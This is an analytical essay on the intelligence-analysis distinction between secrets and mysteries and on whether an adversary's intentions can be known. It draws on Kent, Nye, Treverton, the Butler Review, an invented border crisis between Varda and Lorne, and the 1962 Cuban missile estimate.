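# Secrets, mysteries and whether an adversary's intentions can be known

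## What is the difference between a secret and a mystery?

Intelligence analysts often sort the questions governments ask them into secrets and mysteries. A secret is a fact that someone knows or could establish but the observer cannot see, usually because an adversary hides it. A mystery is a question with no answer yet, because the answer depends on choices or events still to come. The number of warheads on a Soviet missile was a secret because Soviet engineers knew it and American analysts did not. Whether a president will still hold office in a year is a mystery, and the president does not know either.

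Intelligence estimates deal with both secrets and mysteries. An estimate is a formal judgment about something analysts do not know for certain. The best-known American kind is the National Intelligence Estimate, which several agencies write together for senior officials. Sherman Kent, who ran the Office of National Estimates at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), wrote in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he wanted it to show the reader "what is certain knowledge and what is reasoned judgment". In his day, the office drafted the text from the agencies' contributions, about twenty specialists worked on it, and a committee of the agencies, chaired by the Director of Central Intelligence, reviewed it one last time. The tasks of an estimate that Harold Ford lists in *Estimative Intelligence* include projecting likely trends, explaining how particular events might alter them, and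 recording dissent.

Much of an estimate concerns an adversary's capability (what it can do) or its intention (what it means to do). In *The enduring value of secret intelligence*, David Omand, Britain's first Security and Intelligence Co-ordinator, counts both among the things that intelligence officers have to steal. In *The Scientific Intelligencer*, R. V. Jones, the physicist who built up British scientific intelligence in the Second World War, ranks discovering the enemy's intentions among the first principles of war.

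Capabilities are usually easier to study than intentions, since runways and rockets leave physical traces, but analysts can miss them even when nobody is hiding anything. In a lecture, *Reflections on Secret Intelligence* (2005), Omand recalled the frantic search during the Falklands campaign for the size of the runway at Port Stanley. British taxpayers had recently paid for its extra hard-standing as a civil development project, but the information had never reached the defence intelligence database.

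A future capability is harder to estimate than a present one. *Testimony of Joseph Nye* (1996) gives the example of Iran, which might need about ten years to make a nuclear weapon with its own resources, but far less if it bought material and expertise from the former Soviet Union. The ten-year estimate rests mostly on facts about factories and engineers, while the shorter one depends on what various people decide to do.

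### Kent's airfield

Kent drew the line between a secret and a mystery in an imaginary briefing, though he did not contrast the two words himself. An officer points to a map and reports that a reconnaissance aircraft has photographed a new airfield, whose longest runway measures 10,000 feet. He says it is almost certainly a military airfield. He adds that the Blanks (Kent's stand-in for the country) could easily lengthen the runways and make the airfield part of their system of strategic bases. He then says it is possible that they will or, if he feels bolder, that sooner or later they probably will.

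The length of the runway is as close to indisputable fact as intelligence gets, because the camera reproduced almost exactly what was there. The claim that the airfield is military is a judgment. The officer has seen only military aircraft, many of them on protected hardstands, and a support area like those at known military installations. Kent reckoned that this evidence goes about 90 per cent of the way to proof. The answer is still knowable, because the Blanks know what their airfield is for.

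The officer's remark about longer runways is different. He may be estimating something that, in Kent's phrase, "no man alive can know", because the Blanks may not have made up their minds. He has almost no evidence, direct or indirect, and relies on the logic of the situation as he sees it. His remark also mixes a capability with an intention. The photographs bear on whether the terrain allows a longer runway, but hardly at all on whether anyone will build one.

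An analyst can understand the difference between a secret and a mystery and still not know which one a given question concerns. Kent's "may" allows for this. Plans for the extension might already lie in a ministry safe, in which case the officer is guessing at a hidden fact, but he could not tell that from his photographs. Kent had met the same difficulty in a real estimate. In March 1951 a National Intelligence Estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union's satellites "a serious possibility". More than a decade later, Kent still could not say whether the Soviet leaders had reached a decision of which Washington knew little or had reached no binding decision at all. He thought that the estimators owed their readers a clear judgment of likelihood in either case, and he drew up a table matching phrases to odds for that purpose.

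Kent's account is somewhat imprecise, however. He says intelligence writing contains so many judgments because states guard their secrets carefully. This explains why an analyst must guess what an airfield is for, but not why he must guess at a choice the Blanks have yet to make. He would have to guess at that choice even with perfect access to their files.

### Theft and puzzles

Nye gave a handy test for telling secrets from mysteries. He is a political scientist at Harvard who had chaired the National Intelligence Council, which produces the national estimates, and he had written about estimating in the *Foreign Affairs* article *Peering into the future* (1994). In January 1996 he told a commission reviewing the American intelligence agencies that secrets are things you can steal, like the size of the warhead on the SS-20, a Soviet missile. You can't steal the answer to a mystery, because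 the people you would steal it from don't know it either. His example was whether Boris Yeltsin, then president of Russia, would be in power a year later. Yeltsin won re-election that summer, but in January no one in Moscow knew that he would.

Nye believed that the end of the Cold War had raised the share of mysteries among the questions policymakers ask. He concluded that an agency that judges its worth by the material it steals might overlook how much journalists and academics can tell it about a mystery. He compared clandestine reports to a few very good pieces of a jigsaw, and open sources to the picture on the box that shows where they fit. He also wanted several agencies to analyse the same mystery separately. He guessed that in eight cases out of ten State Department analysts would be more optimistic and Defense Intelligence Agency analysts more pessimistic, and he thought the duplication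 was worth the expense.

His own remarks qualify the test, however. He told the commission that perhaps 90 per cent of the useful material on a North Korean question would be clandestine, compared with 10 per cent on AIDS or the environment. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but they imply that stolen information can help with a mystery. Although a spy could not have stolen the answer about Yeltsin, he could have stolen a rival's plans or a medical report, either of which might have changed the estimated odds.

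Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the same council, says "puzzle" where Nye says "secret". His 2007 essay for Smithsonian magazine, *Risks and Riddles*, begins with crosswords, where even a solver who fails knows that an answer exists. The number, location, range and accuracy of Soviet missiles were all puzzles. A mystery has no definitive answer because it is contingent, which for Treverton means that it depends on a future interaction of many factors, some of them unknown. Analysts cannot solve a mystery, but they can frame it by identifying the most important factors and applying some sense of how these have combined in the past and might combine again.

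The Soviet collapse is his main example in *What Should We Expect of Intelligence?* (2011). He argues that the timing of the collapse was a mystery, and that the Soviet Union might still be doddering along if Mikhail Gorbachev had acted differently. He thinks the agencies could fairly have been expected to pay earlier attention to the country's internal weaknesses and to offer some rival accounts of where it was heading. A National Intelligence Estimate did this very late, in 1990, when it set out four scenarios for the following year. The best single prediction he knows of came from a newspaper columnist, Bernard Levin, who wrote in 1977 that change would come from the top and, for convenience, dated it to 14 July 1989, the bicentenary of the French Revolution. Levin's guess was remarkably close, but it does not show that anyone could have discovered the date in 1977, because the date was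 not yet settled.

In *Intelligence for an Age of Terror* (2009) Treverton adds that no evidence can settle a mystery because mysteries are "typically about people, not things". This is a weaker rule of thumb than the appeal to contingency, because some questions about people, such as where a man is hiding, do have answers. The word "typically" allows for such exceptions, but it also means the rule cannot decide a doubtful case.

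### Who thought of it first

Nye told the commission that others had drawn the distinction too, and at least one had done so publicly well before his article. In September 1991 Robert Gates, President Bush's nominee to head the CIA, told the Senate that secrets are things that are "ultimately knowable, stealable" and mysteries are things "where nobody knows what the answer is". The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Nominee Says Mysteries Upstage Secrets* (1991) reported his view that mysteries were multiplying "geometrically" while secrets were declining just as fast.

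A second article in the same newspaper, *Mysteries & Secrets* (1992), quotes Fritz Ermarth, then chairman of the National Intelligence Council. Ermarth said an analyst could ask colleagues to get him the design of an aircraft carrier, but no amount of collection would tell him the future of Iran. This is essentially the same distinction Nye draws. Ermarth, Nye and Treverton all held senior posts on the council, and the pair of terms was probably in common use there. Treverton traces his own version to an article from autumn 1994, a few months after Nye's.

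British officials trace the distinction to a different source. In his 2005 lecture, Omand credited it to Jones, without giving a reference, and described mysteries as things that analysts must divine, such as what dictators might do in circumstances yet to arise. Jones's October 1993 talk to the CIA, printed as *Some Lessons in Intelligence*, covers channels of information, deception, the place of experts and the need for oversight, but does not draw the distinction. For most of what he had to say about intelligence, Jones referred his audience to his two books, *Most Secret War* and *Reflections on Intelligence*. Both came out before 1991, so he may well have used the wording before Gates, but Omand's remark alone does not establish it. Kent had already expressed the idea by 1964 in his airfield example, though not in those two words.

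### Where the tests disagree

Malcolm Gladwell brought the distinction to a much wider public in 2007 with a *New Yorker* article about Enron, the American energy company that had collapsed in a fraud scandal. "Mysteries require judgments and the assessment of uncertainty," he wrote (quoted in Boing Boing, 2007). He emphasised the quantity of information. As Treverton retells the article in Smithsonian magazine, investigators and prosecutors treated Enron as a puzzle because the company had lied or hidden the truth, and the public had received too little information. A year before the scandal, several financial analysts had treated it as a mystery. They worked through Enron's published statements and saw that its celebrated profits were gains it had not yet realised and that it had almost no cash flow. The analysts' difficulty was too much information, since even a summary of one set of the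 company's deals would have run to more than a hundred thousand dense pages.

Nye asks whether anyone knows the answer, Treverton asks whether the answer is contingent, and Gladwell asks whether the observer has too little information or too much. Applying the three tests strictly sorts some familiar questions as follows.

| Question | Does anyone hold the answer? (Nye) | Is the answer contingent? (Treverton) | Too little information or too much? (Gladwell) |
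|---|---|---|---|
| The size of the SS-20's warhead | Yes: secret | No: puzzle | Too little: puzzle |
| Osama bin Laden's whereabouts before the raid of 2011 | Yes: secret | No: puzzle | Too little: puzzle |
| The September 11 plot in the summer of 2001 | Yes: secret | No: puzzle | Too much: mystery |
| The amount of oil in an undrilled field | No: mystery | No: puzzle | Too little: puzzle |
| Yeltsin's hold on power a year ahead | No: mystery | Yes: mystery | Plenty, but it needs judgment: mystery |

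Bin Laden's hiding place was clearly a secret, since the people around him knew where he was and the Americans didn't. The case is useful mainly because it shows that a secret can be hard to uncover. The search took a decade, and according to Treverton, participants in the decision to raid the compound put the odds that bin Laden was inside at no better than six in ten. That is much less certain than Kent's judgment about the airfield, and less certain than many forecasts about future events, such as a forecast that a secure government will last another month. We therefore can't distinguish a secret from a mystery by the degree of doubt. Bin Laden's whereabouts were a secret because there was a fact for the raiders to check, and they would have learned at once if they had the wrong house.

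The tests classify the September 11 plot differently. Treverton wrote in 2007 that the hijackers' plan was a mystery until they boarded their aircraft, because its clues were buried in noise, and that warnings from FBI agents in Minneapolis and Phoenix went unexplored for this reason. Afterwards, he says, the plot became a puzzle and investigators easily picked up the trail. This reasoning uses Gladwell's test. The plan was a secret by Nye's test, because the plotters had one and a well-placed informer could have passed it on. The parts of the plan that the plotters had settled were also a secret by Treverton's own criterion of contingency.

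His later account of the same events also supports this. By the spring of 2000, Treverton writes, two of the hijackers, al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi, were living in San Diego under their own names. The CIA had withheld those names from the main terrorist watch list, the FBI believed the two were abroad, and no agency told the aviation authorities to look for them. These were facts, some of them in public records, and the agencies failed to put them together. It did remain uncertain until the morning of the attack whether the hijackers would go through with it and whether somebody would stop them at the gate. The plot was a secret and only its outcome was a mystery, so calling the whole thing a mystery makes the failure to share two names look more excusable than it was.

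Treverton has a better reason for not classing terrorism as a puzzle: terrorists adapt to their targets. He argues that the Soviet Union would, broadly, act the same way whatever the United States did, so an analyst could count its tanks and rockets without studying the United States. The hijackers, however, chose their method because they had found weak passenger screening and fuel-laden aircraft. He therefore calls even terrorists' capabilities a mystery, since "those capabilities depend, not least, on us". This is true of what a group will be able to do next year, which depends on decisions that neither side has made yet. But what it can do against today's defences is already a fact about the group and those defences. That fact is hard to establish but can be known, and the hijackers managed to establish it.

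Treverton also suggested in 2007 that American analysts should have treated the question of whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a mystery. He thought this might have shifted their attention from technical details to Saddam Hussein's thinking, and to the chance that he was boasting of weapons he lacked in order to frighten his local enemies. In 2011 Treverton listed the same question as a puzzle, which was correct by both Nye's test and his own because Iraq either had the weapons or did not.

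These cases count against Gladwell's criterion, at least as a way of defining secrets and mysteries. The amount of information an analyst has can change while the question stays the same. For example, Enron's cash flow was a matter of present fact however many pages of documents there were, while the profits it had booked in advance depended on future events. Gladwell does describe one kind of failure well, in which people who expect a missing piece keep collecting information when they should be reading what they have.

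Nye's test and Treverton's usually give the same result, and Treverton uses both in his foreword to David Moore's *Sensemaking* (2011). He says that whether North Korea would agree to end its nuclear programme is a mystery, because the question is about the future and its answer is contingent, and because not even Kim Jong Il knows the answer.

The tests give different results in two cases. The first is a fact that nobody has discovered yet. Treverton notes that, to a geologist, any oil field holds a fixed amount of oil, which makes the quantity a puzzle. But before anyone drills, there is no answer to steal. How much a company will eventually pump is a mystery, because that depends on the price. Contingency is the better test here, and it is the reason to define a secret as something that someone knows or could establish.

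The two tests also differ on plans. A government that has decided to attack next month has a plan that a spy can steal, so by Nye's test the plan is a secret. But the attack is still in the future and the government may call it off, so by Treverton's test whether it will happen is a mystery. In a passage that Geopolitic.ro (2024) quotes, Britain's official review of intelligence on Iraq's weapons, which Lord Butler led in 2004, counted the enemy's intentions as knowable, in line with Nye's test.

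### Complexities

Treverton's foreword adds a third class, which he calls complexities, a term he borrowed from the management writer Dave Snowden. He describes them as "shapeless mysteries-plus". In a complexity, many relatively small actors respond to changing circumstances and to one another, so past events give little guidance about what comes next. His standard example is small terrorist groups that form, dissolve and form again while they probe for weak points. An ordinary mystery has some shape. Nobody could say in advance whether North Korea would give up its programme, but analysts knew who would decide and roughly what the decision depended on.

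Puzzles, mysteries and complexities call for different intelligence products. *Intelligence for a complex environment*, Bram Spoor's 2025 doctoral thesis at Leiden, reproduces Treverton's table of the three classes. The analyst delivers the solution to a puzzle and a best forecast for a mystery, perhaps with scenarios. For a complexity, Treverton suggests "sensemaking", followed by a question mark. The word comes from the psychologist Karl Weick and means a joint effort to build and revise a framework while events unfold. Analysts and policymakers would do this together, perhaps by talking rather than writing. On Spoor's reading, the important variables in a complexity are themselves unknown, so an analyst cannot even frame it in probabilities.

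The third class, complexities, adds little to the question of what an observer could know. A complexity is already a mystery by both Nye's test and Treverton's, because nobody holds the answer and the answer depends on things that have not happened. Complexities differ from other mysteries in how well the analyst understands the forces at work. That understanding is a matter of degree, and it can change while the adversary stays the same, for example when someone writes the first good study of a new movement. Moore does not use the third class, even in a book with a foreword by Treverton. He divides problems into tame ones and wicked ones, which are ill-defined and shift whenever anyone tries to solve them. Spoor points out that Moore groups wicked problems with Treverton's mysteries.

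The kind of adversary does not determine the class of a question either. Treverton's foreword treats terrorists as the typical source of complexities, yet it lists whether al-Qaeda possesses fissile material, which is needed to make a nuclear bomb, as a puzzle. That question has a definite answer even though the organisation is shapeless.

The term does have a practical use for analysts. To write a forecast with scenarios, an analyst must know which variables to vary, and one who doesn't should be able to tell the reader so. Omand worried about a related error on the Joint Intelligence Committee, Britain's counterpart to the American estimating bodies. Readers of an assessment might think a speculative judgment was based on more intelligence than it was, so he wanted drafters to state more explicitly how little they had.

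## Is an intention a secret or a mystery?

Authorities on intelligence disagree about whether anyone can know what an adversary intends. Kent counted the Blanks' choice about their runway among the things nobody alive can know, because they might not have made it yet. A short passage on the limits of intelligence in the Butler Review (the Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 2004) was more hopeful. The committee compared intentions with an enemy's order of battle, the list of his units and how they fit together. "The enemy's intentions may not be known, but they too are knowable," it wrote. It kept the word "mysteries" for "what a leader truly believes, or what his reaction would be in certain circumstances". It thought intelligence could inform a judgment on those questions but could not make it certain.

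The committee's confidence makes sense given how agencies collect intelligence. Earlier in the same chapter, it explains that intercepted messages and human sources can yield intelligence on any topic, including intentions and plans, because the information ultimately comes from people. Photographs, which were all that Kent's officer had, mostly show objects. The committee seems to have had in mind an enemy who has already decided, while Kent allowed for one who hasn't, and each was right about the case they considered. They appear to disagree because the word "intention" covers several different things.

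An invented border crisis shows how secrets and mysteries differ. Varda has massed three divisions beside a valley that it and its neighbour Lorne both claim. Lorne has a perfect spy in the Vardan capital. She can read every paper in the country, overhear every conversation and learn whatever any Vardan, including the president, knows or thinks today, but she cannot see the future. No real agent comes close to this, but if even she cannot report what Varda intends, Lorne would gain nothing by recruiting a better spy.

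### Decisions already taken

Suppose the president of Varda has decided to seize the valley at dawn on Friday and has signed the order. This is a settled intention, a decision he has made but may still revoke. The spy can copy the order on Wednesday, so the decision is a secret. The Committee of Privy Counsellors recalls that Allied commanders in the Second World War based innumerable decisions on decrypted German and Japanese plans and orders, and quite often had to act on a single report.

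The spy cannot report on Wednesday that the attack will take place, because the president may lose his nerve or a flood may close the road. Treating the decision and the attack as separate questions also removes the conflict between Nye's test and Treverton's over such plans.

How much the decision reveals about the attack depends on what an intention is. In an influential account, *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the American philosopher Michael Bratman argues that a desire is one consideration among others in a decision, while an intention settles it. A person who intends to do something stops weighing the options, starts working out the means, and rules out other projects that would get in the way. Bratman thinks people need intentions partly because they lack the time to think everything through at every moment, and partly because they have to coordinate with other people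 and with their own later selves. A plan that people reopened at every doubt would serve neither purpose, so intentions tend to resist reconsideration, though a person can drop one, and sometimes should if circumstances change.

Lorne thus has good reason to take the stolen order seriously. Once the president has signed it, his staff move fuel to the border and his generals stop drafting alternatives. He would need a reason to reverse all this, but if he only wanted the valley, he could leave it alone for another week without one. How strong the reason must be depends on the president. If he has already signed and cancelled two such orders, the third is much weaker evidence that he will act.

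Bratman also stresses that plans are usually partial. People often choose a goal and leave the means for later. The president may have decided to take the valley on Friday without choosing between the bridge and the northern road. In that case the spy can tell Lorne the date but not the route, and Lorne would be wrong to suspect her of holding something back.

An intention also differs from a forecast, even when someone states it in the future tense. *Intention* (1957), by the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, begins with this difference. "I am going to be sick" is normally a prediction, which the speaker can support with evidence, such as nausea. "I am going to take a walk" normally expresses an intention, which the speaker would support with a reason for walking. When the Vardan president tells his cabinet that the army is going to take the valley, he is expressing an intention. His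 evidence that the army will succeed may be poor. The spy, who has seen the fuel figures that the president's generals are keeping from him, may be better able than the president to predict where the divisions will be on Saturday.

Another of Anscombe's examples bears on how to judge a spy. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the detective's record, the record is wrong, but if it doesn't match the shopping list, the mistake is in the shopping. The president's order is like the shopping list. It doesn't describe what will happen on Friday, so it isn't false if his divisions stay in their barracks. Nor would their staying there show that the spy was mistaken on Wednesday, when she reported that the order existed. Her report was accurate, and her agency would be wrong to mark her down because the divisions didn't move.

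### Decisions with a condition attached

The president might instead have decided to attack only if Lorne sends troops across the river, which is a conditional intention. The decision exists today, perhaps as a contingency plan in a safe, so the spy can report it just as she could report the order for Friday. But she can't say whether Lorne will send the troops.

The Butler Review classified a leader's reaction in given circumstances as a mystery, as Omand did. This is awkward because a leader may have decided on his reaction in advance, and governments pay staff officers to plan such reactions. A reaction decided in advance is part of the enemy's intentions, which the review called knowable. Its description of a mystery fits only the reactions that the leader has not worked out.

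Secret information is especially useful when a leader has publicly announced a condition. The president may declare that he will fight if a single Lornish soldier crosses the river, without intending to do so. He knows that he is bluffing, so the bluff is a secret. In *The Lightning Flash on the Road to Baghdad* (2004), the historian Peter Hennessy reports that intelligence officials and historians at a 1997 conference at Ditchley agreed that secret sources allow governments to check an adversary's public positions against reality.

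Even so, a sincere conditional intention is often a weaker guide than a settled one. The president can easily resolve in March to fight if Lorne crosses the river, because he expects Lorne to stay on its own side. If Lorne does cross in June, he will have to face the consequences of that resolution for the first time, and he may well reconsider. The condition may also be vague. Suppose the plan provides for an attack "in the event of a serious provocation", and a Lornish patrol boat runs aground on the Vardan bank. The spy can supply the exact wording, but nobody in Varda has yet decided whether a stranded boat counts.

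### A president who has not decided

Now suppose the president has two papers on his desk, one for an attack and one for talks, and has not chosen between them, so his intention is unformed. The spy can report both papers, who wrote them, what the president scribbled in the margins and that he will meet his ministers on Thursday, but she cannot report his choice. Engelsberg Ideas' *The making of an intelligence failure* describes warning as a series of linked stages, any of which can fail. The first is whether information that could reveal an adversary's intentions exists at all. Here the process fails at that stage, so skill at collection makes no difference.

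Hennessy complains of a popular belief, especially strong in newsrooms, that being surprised by a tyrant is an intelligence failure unless Britain and its allies have every tyrant "wired for sound 24 hours a day". The belief exaggerates both what agencies can do and how much they would gain from constant eavesdropping. Lorne has its tyrant under that kind of surveillance and may still be surprised on Thursday.

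The president cannot help, even though he presumably knows his own mind better than anyone. Stuart Hampshire and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why in *Decision, Intention and Certainty* (1958). A person normally knows what he is going to do because he has decided to do it, not because he has studied his own habits, so he lacks this knowledge while he is still deciding. If he claimed to be certain already, on the evidence of his past behaviour, he would be treating the action as something that was going to happen to him, like a sneeze, and he would have nothing left to decide. If the president learns from his own files that he has chosen talks in every previous crisis, he still has to decide whether to choose them now.

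However, a president's indecision is itself a secret, because he knows about it and a spy can report it. That report may be the most useful one she ever sends, because Lorne would then know that it still has time to influence him.

A real agency would have trouble establishing this. If it saw no order, it would have to ask whether none existed or its sources had missed one. The Committee of Privy Counsellors warns that intelligence can be incomplete in ways that nobody can detect. Physical preparations often don't resolve the doubt either. The 1951 estimate on Yugoslavia, which Kent could not classify years later, based its judgment on the extent of the Soviet satellites' military and propaganda preparations. Lorne would expect to see three divisions beside a valley if the president had decided to attack, but also if he had decided to attack only when provoked, or wanted to keep both options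 open until Thursday.

### Aims and beliefs

Varda has wanted the valley for forty years. Its school atlases show the valley as Vardan territory, and every president promises to recover it, so Lorne hardly needs spies to discover this standing aim. Some governments conceal their aims, which are then secrets in the ordinary sense. But an aim is not a decision, whether it is public or secret. In Bratman's terms it is closer to a desire, which has some weight whenever the president deliberates but need not prevail, and this one has not prevailed in forty years.

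Analysts and politicians easily mistake an adversary's aim for a plan, sometimes because a plan would suit their case. Omand quotes a sour remark on this by Sir Victor Goddard, a British air marshal, from the 1930s arguments over German rearmament. He wrote that what passed for intelligence of the enemy's intentions was usually propaganda for a change of government policy, though perhaps honest propaganda. Goddard had his own case to make, since he was defending air ministry estimates that the head of the diplomatic service thought complacent.

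The opposite mistake is to steal a plan and misread the aim behind it. Omand adapts a parable, attributed to Bertrand Russell, about chickens who spy on their farmer. They intercept a message in which he orders much more chicken feed, and their intelligence committee has to decide whether he has resolved to treat them well or is fattening them for slaughter. Omand argues that their answer may depend on what they already assume about farmers rather than on the message. The farmer's aim is still a secret rather than a mystery, because he knows why he ordered the feed and a better-placed spy could find out.

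The same reasoning applies to "what a leader truly believes", which the Butler Review counts as a mystery. Suppose the president believes that Lorne will not fight for the valley. That belief is a present fact about him, which he could confide to his brother, who could sell it. By Nye's test it is a secret, though a well-protected one, because the president may never write it down and may tell each of his ministers something different. The committee was right that an agency usually has to judge what a leader believes, but the same is true of many secrets. The word "mystery" fits better when the leader has no definite belief. The president may never have asked himself whether Lorne would fight, or he may change his view with every briefing. A spy could then report only his confusion, because he has no settled belief to discover.

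### Reactions to the observer

Lorne is considering whether to move a brigade into the valley and wants to know how Varda would respond. If Varda's president has already decided what he would do, the spy can report a conditional intention. If he hasn't, his intention is unformed. The response also depends on what Lorne does, and Lorne hasn't decided, so part of the missing answer can't be found in Varda and would have to come from Lorne's own capital.

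British officials faced a question of this type in August 1956, early in the Suez crisis. Hennessy quotes the Joint Intelligence Committee's warning that if Britain failed to win quickly against Egypt, the consequences in the Arab states and elsewhere might be extremely embarrassing and "cannot be forecast". Those consequences depended on how other governments would respond to a campaign that Britain had not yet fought.

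Lorne's response to a report can also change whether the report comes true. Suppose the spy sends word of an attack planned for Friday, Lorne reinforces the valley on Thursday, and the president cancels. Her report of the plan was accurate, but the attack never came, partly because Lorne believed her. Whether Varda would attack depended on how Lorne used her report, so she could not have given one answer that was correct in every case. She could have answered a narrower question, about what the president had decided to do if Lorne stayed put. The narrower question is usually more useful to a government choosing a policy, since the government can compare the likely results of staying put and reinforcing.

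### Can an observer know what the president does not?

Someone may know the answer to a mystery even though, as Nye pointed out, nobody can steal it. To rule this out, we would have to assume that no one can know what a person will choose better than he does himself, which is false. A woman may know that her husband will order the fish while he is still reading the menu. A private secretary who has watched the president through eleven crises may be confident that he will ask for another week, while the president sincerely believes that he might do anything.

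Hampshire and Hart's argument does not rule this out, because it applies only to the person who is deciding. The president can't settle the question by consulting his record, since he would still have to choose whether to act in keeping with it. Because the choice isn't hers, his secretary, like any other observer, can treat his record as evidence of what he will do, and in this respect she has an advantage over him.

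Some choices that nobody has made are also easy to predict. The president has never decided against handing his capital to Lorne next week, because the idea has never occurred to him. A spy would find no such decision in his papers, yet every analyst in Lorne would confidently predict that he will keep the capital. So it is misleading for Kent to call the Blanks' future choice "literally unknowable", when his own officer was willing to call it probable.

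Nye's test therefore shows that the answer cannot be stolen, but prediction can still be useful, and theft can improve it. Hennessy's list from Ditchley includes the point that acquiring secrets reduces "the opacity and danger" of the mysteries that remain. The conference offered this as common ground among practitioners and did not test it, but the border crisis suggests how it might work. An analyst who knows the true state of the president's fuel stocks, and that the president privately believes Lorne will back down, will predict his choice better than one who has read only the newspapers.

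Predicting a decision can fail in ways that stealing a secret does not. If the president is evenly torn, a telephone call on Thursday morning may tip him, and even a secretary who knows everything about his character will predict his choice little better than chance. A foreign analyst also needs a model of how such a man thinks, and often takes it from their own culture. The Committee of Privy Counsellors calls this error mirror-imaging, the assumption that the practices and values of one's own culture are universal. Omand adds that it is hard for "civilised, often gentle, souls" to believe how brazen a dictator can be. Finally, the president can spoil a prediction if he hears of it, so a forecast about an undecided person is sometimes worth keeping secret even when it uses no secret information. If Lorne's newspapers report that he always asks for another week, for example, he may attack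 on Friday to prove them wrong.

Someone who believes that physics fixes every choice in advance may object that the answer already exists in the president's brain and its surroundings. Even if it does, no Vardan knows it, so a spy cannot steal it. Lorne would have to derive it from an enormous number of facts, using a theory of human choice that no one has. Better theories would make prediction easier, but the safe would still contain no decision until the president had made one.

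### A divided leadership

So far, a single president has ruled Varda. Many governments decide by committee, which makes it less clear who has the intention. Suppose a council of three ministers now rules Varda. The council has three options, which the ministers rank as follows.

| Minister | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | Attack | Blockade | Talks |
| Interior | Blockade | Talks | Attack |
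| Foreign affairs | Talks | Attack | Blockade |

Each of the three ministers has a firm view that the spy can report, but the council as a whole has none. Two ministers prefer an attack to a blockade, two prefer a blockade to talks, and two prefer talks to an attack. Voting theorists call this pattern a cycle, and the Marquis de Condorcet described it in the eighteenth century. Until the council votes, it is untrue that Varda intends to attack.

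The result depends on the order of the votes. If the council first votes between an attack and a blockade, the attack wins but then loses to talks. If it first votes between a blockade and talks, the blockade wins but then loses to an attack. Suppose the chairman has already chosen the second order, and none of the ministers, including the chairman, knows how the other two rank the options. Then no one in Varda knows that the council is about to choose war. The spy, who knows all three rankings and the order of the votes, can work it out the night before. She is still making a prediction, since a minister may change his mind during the discussion or vote tactically, but it is a good prediction, and she has based it entirely on secrets.

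If no one has fixed the order of the votes, she can narrow down the possible outcomes but can't know which one will happen. She can tell Lorne that war is a real possibility even though it is only one minister's first choice, and that the outcome may depend on the order of the votes. She could not learn this just by counting hawks and doves.

A council may also take a decision that its members understand differently. Ministers who cannot agree on war can often agree to authorise "all appropriate measures", even if the defence minister thinks the phrase permits an attack and the foreign minister thinks it forbids one. If the spy steals the minutes, they will appear to record a settled intention, although the council has not agreed whether to attack.

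The people who carry out a decision may not share it or even know of it. The Committee of Privy Counsellors notes that in the most closely guarded weapons programmes, few of those involved see beyond their immediate working environment. A Vardan colonel may believe that his regiment is on exercise, and an agent in his mess will report in good faith that it is. The committee imagines a dozen captured soldiers who agree that a neighbouring battalion has chemical weapons, and one senior member of that battalion who denies it, and it leaves the choice between them to common sense. With intentions, the rank of the sources ought to count for more than their number, because a decision lies with whoever has the authority to take it.

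Leaders can also lose control of their forces. The council may order an attack that its generals quietly refuse to carry out, or a general at the river may decide to cross while the council is still arguing. That general's intention is as settled as the president's was, and a spy at his headquarters could steal it. A spy who covered only the capital would accurately report that the government was undecided, but would miss the general's decision.

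## When a leader had already decided, could others find out?

Intelligence agencies have a mixed record of discovering military decisions that a foreign leader has already made. In 1962 the United States did not discover the Soviet decision to put missiles in Cuba until the missiles were on the island. In 1973 Israel had an agent close to the president of Egypt, but received warning of the Egyptian attack only hours before it began. In 2021 and 2022 the United States and Britain warned for months that Russia might invade Ukraine, but several governments, including Ukraine's, doubted them.

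### Cuba, 1962

The Soviet decision took about three weeks. In May 1962, Nikita Khrushchev put his plan to the Presidium, the ruling committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union (CPSU). He needed two meetings over four days to get it approved, according to the archivists' summary of the CPSU Presidium's *Presidium Protocol 32* (1962). The CPSU Presidium's *Presidium Protocol No. 32 (continued)* (1962) records that the members resolved to "adopt the plan" at the second meeting, on 24 May.

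Ivanov, a general who took notes for the military, left a fuller account. His *Untitled Notes on the Back of the 24 May 1962 Memorandum* (1962) record that the members unanimously approved the operation, code-named Anadyr, subject to Fidel Castro's agreement. A mission went to Cuba disguised as an agricultural delegation and reported back on 10 June. The leadership gave its final approval that day, according to the chronology of the National Security Archive (2013), a collection of declassified documents at George Washington University. The Soviet intention was therefore conditional for seventeen days before it was settled. It was also very well guarded. According to a note on Ivanov's sheet, the document existed in one copy, on seven pages, with no draft.

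The American estimate, CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), was dated 19 September, 101 days after the final approval. It explained the arms buildup as an effort to protect Castro from an American attempt to overthrow him. The analysts thought the Soviets evidently recognised that an offensive base might provoke the intervention they wanted to deter. They accepted that medium-range missiles in Cuba would give Moscow a considerable military advantage, but they thought a submarine base was more likely, and that either would be incompatible with Soviet practice to date. The first ballistic missiles had reached Cuba ten days before the estimate, by the Russian Defence Ministry's dating, reported in The Moscow Times' *Russian Defense Ministry Releases Cuban Missile Crisis Records* (2017).

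The estimators also wrote about Soviet choices as if they were still open. They said the Soviet Union "may be tempted" to send light bombers and more short-range missiles, and that the decision would depend on how Moscow expected Washington to react. Khrushchev had made such a decision on 7 September, twelve days before the estimate, so it was already a secret rather than a mystery. According to the National Security Archive, he added twelve launchers for short-range Luna rockets, with nuclear warheads, and six nuclear bombs for IL-28 light bombers, and he turned down a proposal for a third weapon.

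Kent, whose office had drafted the estimate, defended it two years later in a classified article, *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964). He admitted that the estimators "came down on the wrong side" but denied that they had mishandled the evidence. They had no information about a Soviet decision. The CIA's inspector general later reviewed the reports from human observers and found eight that could be related to the missiles. Kent thought two or three of these should have made the estimators pause, but none of those had reached Washington by 19 September. He doubted that anyone would have picked them out even if they had, because more than a thousand other reports supported almost any theory, and aerial photographs kept proving observers on the ground wrong.

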